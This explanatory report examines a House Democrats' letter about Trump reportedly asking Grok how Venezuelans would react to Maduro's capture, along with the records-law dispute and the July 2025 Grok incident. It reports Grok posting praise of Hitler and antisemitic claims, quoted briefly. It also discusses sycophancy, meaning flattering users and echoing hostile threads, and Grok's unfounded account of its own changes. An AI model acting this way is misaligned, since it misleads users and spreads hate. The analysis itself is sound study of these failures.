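# Grok's reliability record in the House Democrats' letter on Trump's use of AI

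## What does the letter say about Grok, and why was it written?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. People use Grok on Musk's social network, X, or through a separate app, and xAI supplies a version called Grok Gov to US government bodies, including the military.

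On 28 October 2026, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin of Maryland and Robert Garcia of California, wrote to President Donald Trump about Grok. In the letter, published by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), they asked whether Trump had been taking the chatbot's advice on official business, told him that any such exchanges belonged to the United States, and requested a briefing. Raskin was the ranking member, or most senior minority-party member, of the House Judiciary Committee, and Garcia held the same position on the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Ranking members can ask for documents but cannot issue subpoenas on their own authority, so the White House was free to ignore the request.

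A TIME magazine article published on 1 October prompted the letter. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) recounts the article's main disclosure: according to an official who was present, Trump spent hours at an Oval Office meeting with Musk in December 2025 asking Grok about his presidency and legacy. One question was how Venezuelans would react if US forces captured their president, Nicolás Maduro, which they did on 3 January 2026. Musk had earlier advised Trump and led the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting body. *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions* (Kimmins, 2026) reports that Musk's departure was announced in May 2025.

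House Democrats had already been asking about Grok and private messaging. FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government* describes an earlier letter asking the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, about its testing of the chatbot. In October 2025, Garcia and a colleague asked X and Trump's own network, Truth Social, to keep administration officials' private messages. That request, which the Office of Congressman Suhas Subramanyam (2025) announced, followed reports that Trump had publicly posted a message he meant to send privately to the attorney general.

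Civilian agencies were meanwhile adopting Grok. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the health department, the Treasury and the government's personnel office all use it to some degree. The Agriculture Department is sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the security approval for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data. In February 2026, more than 30 civic groups urged the White House budget office for the third time to remove Grok from federal agencies.

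### How a chatbot produces an answer

Raskin and Garcia call the technology both error-prone and easy to manipulate. Both charges depend on how a chatbot composes a reply.

Grok is built on a language model, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust until the model predicts well how a piece of text continues. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, in enormous quantities of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. Nobody enters facts about Venezuela one at a time. The model retains whatever helped it predict text about the country.

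After this stage, a model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers teach it how to behave through post-training. They show it sample answers, score its own attempts (often with the help of other models) and adjust its numbers again to make preferred answers more likely. Tone, refusals and political slant depend heavily on post-training, because whoever sets the scoring decides what counts as a good answer. Scoring that rewards pleasing the user can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

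When someone asks a question, the developer's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, on matters such as tone, forbidden topics or how to treat news reports. If the product has live search, the software may also look up web pages or X posts and add them. The model takes in all of this along with the earlier conversation, computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Nothing in this basic loop checks whether the reply is true. Engineers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination.

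A developer can alter the answers at several points, with widely varying effort. Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and affects every conversation that uses it. Another round of post-training takes longer, and its effects are harder for outsiders to trace. Changing what the search tool returns can shift the answers without changing the model. Users also shape the reply, since a leading question makes some continuations more likely than others.

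The same loop produces a chatbot's explanations of its own behavior. If a user asks why it gave an offensive answer, the model writes a plausible reason. It has no access to the engineers' change log unless someone has put that log into the text.

### The objections, in the letter's order

Raskin and Garcia begin by asking whether Trump has "actually been soliciting advice" from Grok, but when they raise their objections, they state as fact that he consulted the chatbot. Their footnotes for this claim cite the TIME article and a TechCrunch article published the same day about the same meeting, so the claim comes from a single magazine report.

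The House Democrats first object that Trump consulted Grok "but not Congress", which has the constitutional power to declare war, before sending forces to Venezuela. This constitutional objection would hold even if he had never used a chatbot. They also object to the technology itself, which they call "highly manipulable and demonstrably error-prone", and give two military examples of error. CNN reported that US forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose author had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Bloomberg linked a strike on an Iranian elementary school, which killed at least 123 children, partly to the military's "overreliance" on AI. The House Democrats suggest that other decisions, including the war on Iran itself, might have a similar origin, but they offer no evidence for this.

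On the evidence given, neither military case involves Grok. AFP's report on the letter, published in The Korea Times as *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), made the same point and added that no evidence had emerged that the chatbot determined the Venezuelan operation. The two cases show that officials can act on a machine's mistake before anyone catches it, but they provide little evidence of how often Grok in particular is wrong.

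Raskin and Garcia also argue that the "unsecured use of AI chatbots" by Trump and his closest advisers endangers national security, and they cite two leaks as support. According to the New York Times, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shared details of impending strikes with his wife, brother and personal lawyer over the messaging app Signal. Raskin and Garcia also state as fact that a US soldier used classified information to place large bets on Maduro's fall on Polymarket, a website for wagers on world events, though the Justice Department press release they cite announces a criminal charge, not a conviction. They fault the federal regulator of such markets for continuing to allow bets on invasions.

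Neither leak involved a chatbot. The letter uses them to show that this administration handles secrets carelessly, and then reasons by analogy. It could have argued more directly from how chatbots work. A question typed into a commercial chatbot normally travels to the provider's computers, where the company may store it and where employees, contractors or intruders may be able to read it. Here the question itself was sensitive, because asking how Venezuelans would take Maduro's capture, weeks before the raid, hints that a raid is under consideration. How serious the exposure was depends on which version of Grok was running and under what contract, and the letter's account of the meeting covers neither. The letter does point out that the chatbot's owner has large business interests in China, an ally of Maduro.

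The letter's last objection is that AI opens the presidency to "malign influence from unknown and unaccountable third parties", because designers can tune a chatbot to serve their own commercial, political or personal ends. All the evidence for this objection concerns Grok. The Democrats cite a report by Faiz Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk told engineers to embrace sexualised material, and they connect this to the millions of sexualised images that Grok generated over 11 days, an estimated 23,000 of which depicted children. They also cite the case of a Wyoming man who used Grok to make explicit images of his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and Grok's praise of Adolf Hitler in July 2025, after Musk had set out to make it less "politically correct".

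To prove that Musk caused the Hitler posts, Raskin and Garcia quote Grok's own statement that "Elon's recent tweaks" were responsible. This is weak evidence because Grok composed the explanation in the same way as the posts. The claim may still be true, but it needs support from xAI's engineers or from the instructions they wrote. The word "unknown" also fits the examples poorly, since each concerns a company and an owner that Raskin and Garcia name.

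| Incident | Source the letter gives | Does it involve Grok? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's questions about Maduro, December 2025 | TIME; TechCrunch | Yes, by one official's account |
| False intelligence report on a Chinese ship | CNN | Not shown; an unnamed chatbot |
| Strike on an Iranian elementary school | Bloomberg | Not shown; "artificial-intelligence technology" |
| Hegseth's sharing of strike plans | New York Times | No; a messaging app |
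| Soldier's bets on Maduro's fall | Justice Department | No; a betting site |
| Millions of sexualised images | Siddiqui and colleagues; footnote 16 | Yes |
| Explicit images of a child in Wyoming | Footnote 17 | Yes |
| Praise of Hitler, July 2025 | Footnotes 18 and 19 | Yes |

Four of the eight incidents involve Grok. Only one of these, the Oval Office session, relates to advice to a government, and there is less public evidence for it than for the other three.

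### What the authors wanted preserved

The legal part of the letter rests on the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Until the 1970s, presidents owned their papers and took them when they left office. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) traces the change to Richard Nixon, who after resigning reached an agreement that would have allowed the eventual destruction of his Oval Office tapes. Congress responded by taking control of Nixon's records, and four years later it extended the rule to his successors.

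Raskin and Garcia rely on two provisions. The first, 44 U.S.C. 2202, gives the United States complete "ownership, possession, and control" of presidential records. The second, 44 U.S.C. 2201, defines these as documentary materials, including electronic recordings in any form, that the president, his immediate staff or his advisory offices create or receive in the course of activities that relate to, or affect, his official or ceremonial duties. Raskin and Garcia reason that Trump creates a record when he asks a chatbot a question as part of his work, and receives one when it answers. They apply this to chatbots from any company, naming ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity along with Grok.

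This reading of the statute is persuasive, at least for the question about Maduro. The Act excludes material of a "purely private or nonpublic character", and Trump's lawyers might argue that this covers his questions about his own legacy, but a question about seizing a foreign head of state is hard to describe as private. Wilkinson reports that the National Archives already gives federal agencies similar advice, telling them to keep AI exchanges that they rely on to make decisions or conduct official business, though each agency judges for itself which exchanges qualify. Agencies are covered by a different law, the Federal Records Act, which has never applied to the president.

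If the session ran on Musk's phone or under his account, xAI may hold the log, and the White House may never have had a copy to preserve.

Raskin and Garcia wrote that Americans "have a right to know" what the chatbot told Trump, but preserving the chats under the Presidential Records Act, the law they invoke, would not let the public or the two congressmen read them soon. A sitting president has exclusive control over access to his records, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act gives Congress no right to see them while he is in office. The public must wait at least five years after he leaves, which for Trump means until 2034, and some categories of records can stay closed for twelve years.

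The Democrats therefore made a second request, for a closed-door briefing by 5 p.m. on 11 November. According to Wilkinson, it was to cover the White House's rules for keeping prompts and answers, its contracts with chatbot companies, its means of detecting breaches of the rules, its cybersecurity safeguards, its controls on who can see the data, and any past incidents that had raised concern. Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026) reports that the Democrats also asked whether companies could train their models on what officials typed, what stopped staff from entering classified information, and whether Trump had consulted Grok in front of people outside the government, including Musk. The answers would probably matter more than the transcript of one conversation, since they would show whether the December session was unusual or part of a regular practice.

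The press release *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s AI Chatbot Conversations* (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2026) quotes the letter's plainest statement of suspicion, a sentence asking whether "an unelected oligarch" is influencing policy through "his AI-generated alter ego".

### The dispute over the Presidential Records Act

Raskin and Garcia present the duty to preserve records as settled law, but the administration rejects it. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch customarily treats as binding, concluded that the whole Act is unconstitutional and that the president "need not further comply with its dictates". In October a White House spokeswoman, Lauren Bis, repeated to NPR that the Act is unconstitutional (*Do Americans own the president's papers?*, 2026).

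The office argued that Congress may legislate only where the Constitution gives it power, and that no such power covers a president's papers. Congress had not regulated those papers for nearly two centuries, which the office took as a sign that Congress had no authority over them. A 1977 Supreme Court decision upholding the law on Nixon's records clearly counts against this argument. The office replied that the earlier law covered one identified set of materials in extraordinary circumstances, while the 1978 Act governs every president permanently. It also argued that the Court had decided the case wrongly.

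The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress on law and policy, sets out several answers. In 1977 the Court said expressly that Congress had important interests in preserving such materials. The Constitution also lets Congress make rules for property belonging to the United States, a power that the Justice Department's lawyers did not discuss. This second answer is open to challenge because the records belong to the United States only if Congress could validly declare that they do, which is the point in dispute. A third answer looks stronger because the Act contains a clause that keeps the rest of it in force, including the duty to preserve records, even if the provision giving congressional committees limited access to a former president's records is invalid.

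The only court known to have ruled on the opinion sided against the White House. On 20 May 2026, in a suit by the Freedom of the Press Foundation and others, Judge John Bates granted a preliminary injunction, which holds while the case continues. *FPF v. Trump PI Order* (2026) requires the Executive Office of the President, the White House Office, the vice president's office and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to comply fully with the Presidential Records Act from 26 May. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* lists Stephen Miller, the deputy chief of staff, among those bound by the order. Bates also found that the White House's April records guidance probably fell short of the statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026).

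The order does not bind Trump personally. Bates wrote that courts generally may not direct a president in his official duties, but that the staff's obligations still apply to records a president creates and passes to them (The Daily Record, 2026). If Trump asked Grok a question and didn't send the exchange to anyone, his staff might have nothing to keep. The December meeting took place months before the injunction, so much depends on whether anyone saved the conversation at the time.

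The administration appealed, arguing that the Act is burdensome and discourages advisers from speaking frankly. Three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 16 October, twelve days before Raskin and Garcia wrote their letter. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the judges pressed the government's lawyer to identify any limit on a president's authority over his work documents. There appears to be no decision yet, and the losing side may well appeal to the Supreme Court.

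### The White House reply and the midterm elections

The White House's only known response is one sentence that an unnamed official gave to Politico, the news outlet that first obtained the letter. Kimmins quotes it as "The White House preserves all required records in accordance with the law." AFP, in The Korea Times, reports the same remark and adds that the White House did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. The official neither confirmed nor denied that Trump had consulted Grok. The statement also leaves unclear which records the White House considers "required", since the administration holds the Act to be void and keeps records under a court order it is trying to overturn.

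No briefing has been publicly reported, either by the 11 November deadline or since, and no fuller written answer has come to light.

The two House Democrats wrote the letter six days before the midterm elections. Cortellessa noted then that both men would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. Democrats won both the House and the Senate, and they take control in January 2027. A committee chair, unlike a ranking member, can usually obtain a subpoena. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI from the new Congress. Trump could respond to a subpoena for the chats by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to withhold confidential communications, and the dispute could then be in court for a long time. A subpoena to xAI might be quicker if the company still has the log, although Trump could sue to block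 that too.

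## What did Trump reportedly ask Grok, and was the answer sound?

Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a long TIME profile of Trump, gives his conversation with Grok only a few sentences, which Goddard's *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes word for word. The profile calls the December 2025 meeting with Musk "clandestine". US forces were by then firing missiles at Venezuelan boats that Trump alleged were smuggling drugs. Trump questioned Grok for hours, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. An official who was present told TIME that Grok described Maduro as a repressive dictator whom Venezuelans deeply disliked, and answered that many of them were likely to celebrate if he fell. The raid came the following month, and people did celebrate in the streets. Officials said the episode left Trump thinking Grok was "ingenious".

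### Who told TIME, and what they could know

The accounts of Trump's question and Grok's answer both come from one unnamed official, who was in the room and so was well placed to report the gist. But the session lasted hours, and the story appeared about ten months later, so the official may have been summarizing from memory one exchange among many.

TIME cites "officials" as its source for Trump's admiration for Grok, but does not say that all of them were at the meeting. Some may have heard him praise the chatbot afterwards. TIME's report included no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Before the Venezuela Raid, Trump Asked Musk's Grok How Venezuelans Would React* (2026).

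No one has published Trump's prompts, Grok's full answer or the version of Grok that produced it. InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026), a Ukrainian report, also notes that there is no public record of the dialogue. The full answer might have gone on to warn about who would govern after Maduro, or to urge Trump to act. Without the prompts, nobody can tell whether he asked neutrally or made clear which answer he wanted. The version matters because a model with live search could have looked up recent polling, while one without it could draw only on its training.

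Some of the coverage made the evidence look stronger than it is. TIME paraphrased Grok's reply, but Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) put the description of Maduro in quotation marks, as if quoting Grok directly. So did a story by the Spanish news agency EFE, which the Venezuelan newspaper La Verdad published as *Time revela que Trump consultó a la IA Grok sobre cómo reaccionarían* (2026).

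### From the boat strikes to the raid

The United States began building up its forces in the Caribbean in mid-August 2025 and started striking boats at the start of September. By mid-December it was also blockading Venezuelan oil. The Oval Office meeting took place that month, but TIME does not give the date. At about two in the morning on 3 January 2026, US forces attacked in and around Caracas, and within two and a half hours they had seized Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. They took the couple to New York, where Maduro faces drug-trafficking charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, was sworn in as acting president two days later.

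The military campaign was therefore more than three months old when Trump asked Grok his question. Neither the dates nor TIME's account shows whether he had already decided to capture Maduro or was still considering it.

### Three claims that the coverage ran together

The best-supported claim is that Trump asked the question. It has a witness, though only one, and no one involved has publicly denied it.

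Many outlets went further and reported that Grok had encouraged him. TechCrunch, whose article the letter cites alongside TIME's, wrote that the chatbot had reportedly "encouraged" him. Makarychev (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, made the same claim without "reportedly" and suggested that Trump had also ordered the boat strikes on a chatbot's advice. The TIME passage doesn't support that suggestion, and the strikes began about three months before the meeting.

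The official described a prediction that crowds would cheer. That may well encourage a president who is considering a raid, but it is different from a chatbot recommending one. EFE noted that TIME did not report any direct recommendation to capture Maduro.

The strongest claim is that Grok's answer influenced Trump's decision. Tomazin (2026), in *Jaw-Dropping Way Trump, 80, Got Talked Into a War Is Leaked*, and Zhang (2026), in *Trump Used Grok to Help Talk Him Into Illegal Invasion*, both make it in their headlines. Tomazin's opening sentence also says Trump spent hours asking whether Venezuelans would celebrate. TIME instead reported that he spent the hours asking about his presidency and legacy in general, and that the Maduro question was one of many. Euronews was more cautious and phrased the claim as a question in its headline, *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?*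 (2026).

Raw Story reported that Trump was "leaning heavily" on Grok and had dismissed polling on public fears about AI because he had already made up his mind from using the chatbot. Bot Mutiny's account of the same episode quotes an aide as saying that Trump did not seem to care about the polling, but does not mention Grok as the reason.

The remark about Grok being "ingenious" is not evidence that the chatbot determined the operation, and AFP noted in The Korea Times that such evidence is missing. Trump formed that opinion after the celebrations, so it cannot explain an order he gave before them. It may be better evidence of how he treated Grok's answers later.

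The claim about influence could still be true. The chatbot might have swayed a close decision, or reassured Trump after he had already decided. Determining which happened would require knowing when the exchange took place and when Trump decided on the raid, as well as testimony from the people who advised him in between.

### Was the prediction right?

Grok reportedly made two statements that evidence can test: that Maduro was deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would celebrate his fall.

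Good evidence for the first claim existed before anyone asked. Maduro claimed victory in the July 2024 presidential election, but the opposition collected and published tally sheets from polling stations that showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. News organizations around the world covered those figures, so a chatbot could have learned them in training or found them with a quick search.

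Pollsters tested the second soon after the raid. Three days after it, the Caracas firm Meganálisis began a survey of more than 1,000 people inside Venezuela, according to CBS News' *Survey shows strong support for U.S. role in Venezuela after Maduro's removal*. Latin Times summarizes a survey that the research company Premise ran for The Economist the following week. CSIS's *Venezuelans Welcome U.S. Intervention, But Hope for a Rapid Democratic Transition Post-Maduro* (2026) reports that Gold Glove Consulting, run by a former adviser to Barack Obama, carried out the first face-to-face poll at the end of the month.

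| Poll inside Venezuela | Dates in 2026 | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Meganálisis | From 6 January | 92% grateful to Trump for removing Maduro |
| Premise for The Economist | 9–13 January | 13% expressed even mild opposition; more than half thought better of the United States |
| Gold Glove Consulting | Late January | 55% supported Maduro's arrest; 83% optimistic |

The gap between 92% and 55% is too wide to be chance, since a random sample of 1,000 people usually gives results within about three percentage points of the truth. The wording probably explains part of the gap, because a person can be glad that Maduro is gone and still dislike the way a foreign army removed him. Fear may also explain some of it, since Maduro's former deputy was in charge and a respondent might hesitate to tell a stranger at the door that the arrest was a good thing. Even the lowest figure is a majority, which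 is more than enough to justify "many".

These polls covered people inside the country. Millions of other Venezuelans had left during Maduro's rule, and they were probably even more eager to see him fall. CBS News describes the news reverberating through South Florida's large Venezuelan community, which is evidence of attention more than of opinion.

Reactions varied. EFE wrote of celebrations among sections of the population, a narrower phrase than TIME's. Hummel and Algarra (2026), in *Hopes and fears in Venezuela one month after Maduro capture*, found relief, anger and loyalty in Caracas, where Maduro's supporters were demanding his return. These findings do not contradict Grok's reported answer, which used the word "many", not "all".

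The answer was sound but vague, and anyone who had followed the 2024 election could have given it. It was very hard to get wrong because "many" specifies no number and "likely" leaves room for error.

### What the question left out

Trump's question assumed the capture would succeed and was about the mood afterwards. The decision to launch the raid also depended on the chance that it would fail, the number of people it would kill, and whether it was lawful. The raid killed at least 23 Venezuelan soldiers (47 by another count), 32 Cuban military and security personnel and two civilians, and injured seven US soldiers. Several governments condemned it as a breach of international law. A forecast of crowds in the street has no bearing on these considerations and does not compare the raid with alternatives such as continued sanctions or negotiation.

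Even a perfect forecast of the consequences would not amount to advice, because someone would still have to decide how many deaths, and how much damage to relations with other countries, Maduro's removal was worth. Two presidents who accepted the same forecast could make opposite decisions if they weighed those harms differently.

The most important omission was probably who would govern next. Political Wire's *Venezuelans Say Machado Should Lead Country* (2026) describes an AtlasIntel poll in which 51.6% of people living in Venezuela wanted the opposition leader María Corina Machado to take over and 14% wanted Rodríguez. Rodríguez has governed since, with US backing. In Gold Glove Consulting's slides (2026), 23% of respondents viewed her favorably and 73% unfavorably. Opinion of her work was less harsh, with 37% rating it good or excellent and 41% bad or very bad, according to Latin Times.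 In the same poll, Machado led her by 67% to 25% in a hypothetical election.

No such election has taken place. On 7 January, reporters asked Trump whether US oversight would last three months, six months, a year or longer, and he answered, "I would say much longer" (Washington Examiner, *Trump says US could control Venezuela ‘much longer’ than a year*, 2026). When asked about elections in July, he replied, "They're not really ready for them yet" (PBS NewsHour, *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections*, 2026).

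The public was grateful but also had reservations from the start. WLRN (2026) reported that most Meganálisis respondents thought Trump cared more about oil than about human rights. Gold Glove's respondents thought security had worsened since the raid, and many of the younger ones still planned to emigrate. CSIS noted that almost two months after Maduro's capture, hundreds of political prisoners were free but hundreds more remained in jail. Chatham House called the public mood "hopeful but wary" and warned that discontent would increase without a dependable legal system to support jobs and growth.

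Nobody has reported that Trump asked Grok about any of these things. The official may have remembered only the answer that events seemed to confirm.

### Sycophancy, and why one success proves little

Sycophancy, the tendency to please the user, could have shaped the answer. Hours of questions about "his" presidency had probably revealed that the user was Trump. His question about capturing Maduro, asked when his forces were already attacking Venezuelan boats, also suggested which answer he would welcome.

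In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 leading models with human advisers on personal dilemmas. The models endorsed the user's conduct about 50% more often than people did. In two further experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better, had more trust in the model that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. The study dealt with private conflicts, not foreign policy, so the 50% figure can't be applied to the Oval Office. The finding about trust is more worrying here, because it suggests that users don't easily notice flattery and may prefer it.

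The reported answer was accurate, so flattery isn't needed to explain it. An honest model and a sycophantic one would probably have given much the same answer about Maduro. The celebrations were therefore poor evidence that Grok could be trusted.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Trump hoped for celebrations and thought Grok was equally likely to be reliable, answering about 95% of such questions correctly, or sycophantic, always predicting what the user hopes for. A reliable Grok would have had a 95% chance of predicting the celebrations, and a sycophantic one a 100% chance. Once the crowds appeared, his confidence that Grok was reliable should therefore have fallen from 50% to about 49%. A correct prediction that he did *not* want to hear would have been far stronger evidence of reliability, because a sycophantic Grok would never have made it.

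Timing adds to the problem because crowds appear within hours, while a stalled election or a decline in security takes months to become obvious. By then, few people will connect it with what a chatbot left out. A user who judges the tool by the first news reports will tend to remember the correct prediction. The user may then trust the tool on much harder questions, such as how a foreign government would respond to an attack, where there is no well-known election result to draw on.

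An aide could easily check for flattery by asking Grok the same question in a new conversation that doesn't identify the president, asking it for the strongest case against the raid, or comparing its reply with that of another company's model and with the judgment of people who know Venezuela. TIME's account does not mention anyone doing so. Grok's owner, the person best placed to explain its limits, was in the room.

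## Why did Grok praise Hitler in July 2025?

Five months before the Oval Office meeting, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler and repeated attacks on Jews. Raskin and Garcia cite the episode as proof that a chatbot's owner can make it reflect his politics. Their argument depends on what caused the posts, and xAI's explanation differs from theirs.

### From Musk's complaints to xAI's apology

In June 2025 Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been "more frequent and deadly" than left-wing violence since 2016. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) notes that this was correct. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to have it "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", filling gaps and deleting errors. According to Informed Comment (2025), the idea was for Grok to revise its own training data, which would affect only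 models that xAI trained afterwards.

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reports that the company added several lines to Grok's published system prompt at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time that Sunday. In them, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased.

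The worst posts appeared on Tuesday 8 July. In one thread, a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* quotes the reply, which named her as Cindy Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in that month's Texas floods, and added, "and that surname? Every damn time". When other users asked what this meant, Grok answered that people with such surnames, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. CBS News recorded these answers before they disappeared.

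Grok had probably also accused the wrong person. NPR found a 2021 TikTok, from four years before the floods, that appears to be the same video, and the X account that Grok tagged seems to have been unconnected to the woman.

Another user asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jews. Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question." Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and wrote violent rape narratives at users' request.

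xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. X deleted some of the posts in the evening. A statement on Grok's account, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reproduces, announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". On 9 July Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot, and Poland said that it planned to report xAI to the European Commission. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned the same day but did not mention the posts.

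On 12 July xAI apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior" and published a technical explanation.

### The published prompt and the restored instructions

The "politically incorrect" line was the first suspect, and xAI's engineers treated it as a possible cause when they deleted it on 8 July. In its statement of 12 July, xAI did not mention that line. It instead blamed an update to the software that prepares X posts for Grok, which it described as separate from the language model. According to the company, the update accidentally restored a set of discarded instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes, and traced the behavior to three lines.

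| Instructions | In force | Wording that matters here |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | From 6 July; line removed 8 July | Do not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, if "well substantiated" |
| Restored old instructions | 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, Pacific time | "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; reflect the post's tone and context; reply "just like a human" and keep it engaging |
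| Revised published prompt | After the incident | "politically incorrect" claims need empirical evidence; treat both media and X users as biased |

The restored lines could have made Grok echo the hostility in a thread and then build on it. When someone tags Grok, the software passes the model its instructions together with earlier posts from the thread. On 8 July the instructions called for a reply that matched the thread's tone, entertained the reader and risked giving offense. In a thread full of hostility to Jews, a hostile reply would best fit those instructions. That reply would then become part of the thread, so the model would receive an antisemitic answer along with the next question. xAI described this effect when it wrote that the lines caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had triggered earlier, "including any hate speech in the same X thread".

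This account fits the Hitler answer well. The user asked the question beneath a post by Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, and the wording invited that kind of answer. The account also fits Musk's comment on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In 2016, Twitter users similarly baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within a day of its release.

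That explanation fits the surname remark less well because "Who is this lady?" is a neutral question, although other posts in the thread may have set the tone. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also reports that Grok made some of the Nazi references without prompting.

The published line explains Grok's general tendency to provoke. In New York Times tests summarized by The Decoder, Grok reversed its answer about political violence after the July instructions and blamed the left, so a prompt can evidently change what Grok presents as fact within days. But the line called for substantiated claims, and Informed Comment points out that the new instructions did not explicitly order hate speech. The Decoder also reports that xAI restored a stricter version of the line after the incident. Grok did not resume praising Hitler on anything like the same scale,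 so the line was probably not enough by itself to cause the posts.

The order of events is a better test of xAI's explanation. The published lines went up about 31 hours before the faulty update, so during that time Grok should have been running with the new instructions but without the old ones. If the antisemitic posts began only after 11 p.m. on Monday, xAI's explanation is much better supported, but the faulty update cannot have caused any that came earlier. The reporting suggests that some did come earlier, though it doesn't settle the matter. The Hill dates the change in Grok's posts from the Friday update, and *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler* describes a "multi-day series of tirades", which is hard to fit into 16 hours.

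Outsiders can partly check whether the old instructions existed. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these prompts, found that the line about offending people who are politically correct is absent from the history of xAI's published prompts. The line could still be real, because xAI may have used it before it began publishing prompts in May 2025 or kept it in unpublished code. Another restored line told Grok not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) had reported on 8 July, four days before xAI's statement, that a prompt from two months earlier contained a similar warning, so at least one of the supposedly discarded instructions resembles one that xAI had used.

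Neither explanation accounts for where the antisemitism came from. An instruction to be provocative does not contain the idea that a surname reveals a conspiracy, so the model must have picked that up in training or from posts in its input. *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X* (Beacken and Becker, 2025) argues that Grok reproduced tropes that circulate widely online, including on X. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, made a similar point to NPR about models trained on unfiltered internet text. Other developers' models learn from much of the same internet, so this material alone cannot explain why Grok published the tropes.

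xAI also left gaps in its account of its own procedures. It wrote that it tests the X version of Grok against many kinds of user before releasing changes, but not how this update got through, who made it, or why discarded instructions were still in the code. The announcement of 8 July about banning hate speech "before Grok posts" suggests that any earlier filter was weak or missing.

On this evidence, the restored instructions probably triggered the worst posts, though xAI had already pushed Grok toward provocation two days earlier. The failure still matters despite the company's explanation, because Grok went along with users even when that meant violating its normal standards. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, which is also the main worry about the questions Trump asked.

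### The letter's version, and Grok's account of itself

Raskin had already raised the posts in 2025, when he co-signed a letter about xAI's Pentagon contract (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). In the 2026 letter, he and Garcia say that Musk disliked Grok's factual answers and "tweaked Grok's algorithm" to stop politically correct ones, and that the MechaHitler posts came "as a result".

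Good evidence supports the first half of the letter's claim. Musk complained in public, and weeks later xAI published instructions that moved Grok in the direction he wanted. But the letter links the tweak to his vow to rewrite human knowledge, which was a plan for new training data, while the documented change was to Grok's instructions. The letter also omits xAI's explanation. Nobody has shown that Musk ordered the instructions to be restored or wanted the posts that followed.

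To connect Musk to the posts, Raskin and Garcia rely on Grok's remark that "Elon's recent tweaks" had dialed down the "woke filters". Grok wrote this in reply to a user who asked about the change, four days after Musk had announced the improvement on the same network. A model could write the sentence from the question and the announcement alone, without any information about what engineers had done. The Forward cautioned at the time that such replies might not be accurate.

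The remark has some value because the published line, if it was in force, could have influenced the answer, but anyone can read that line without asking Grok.

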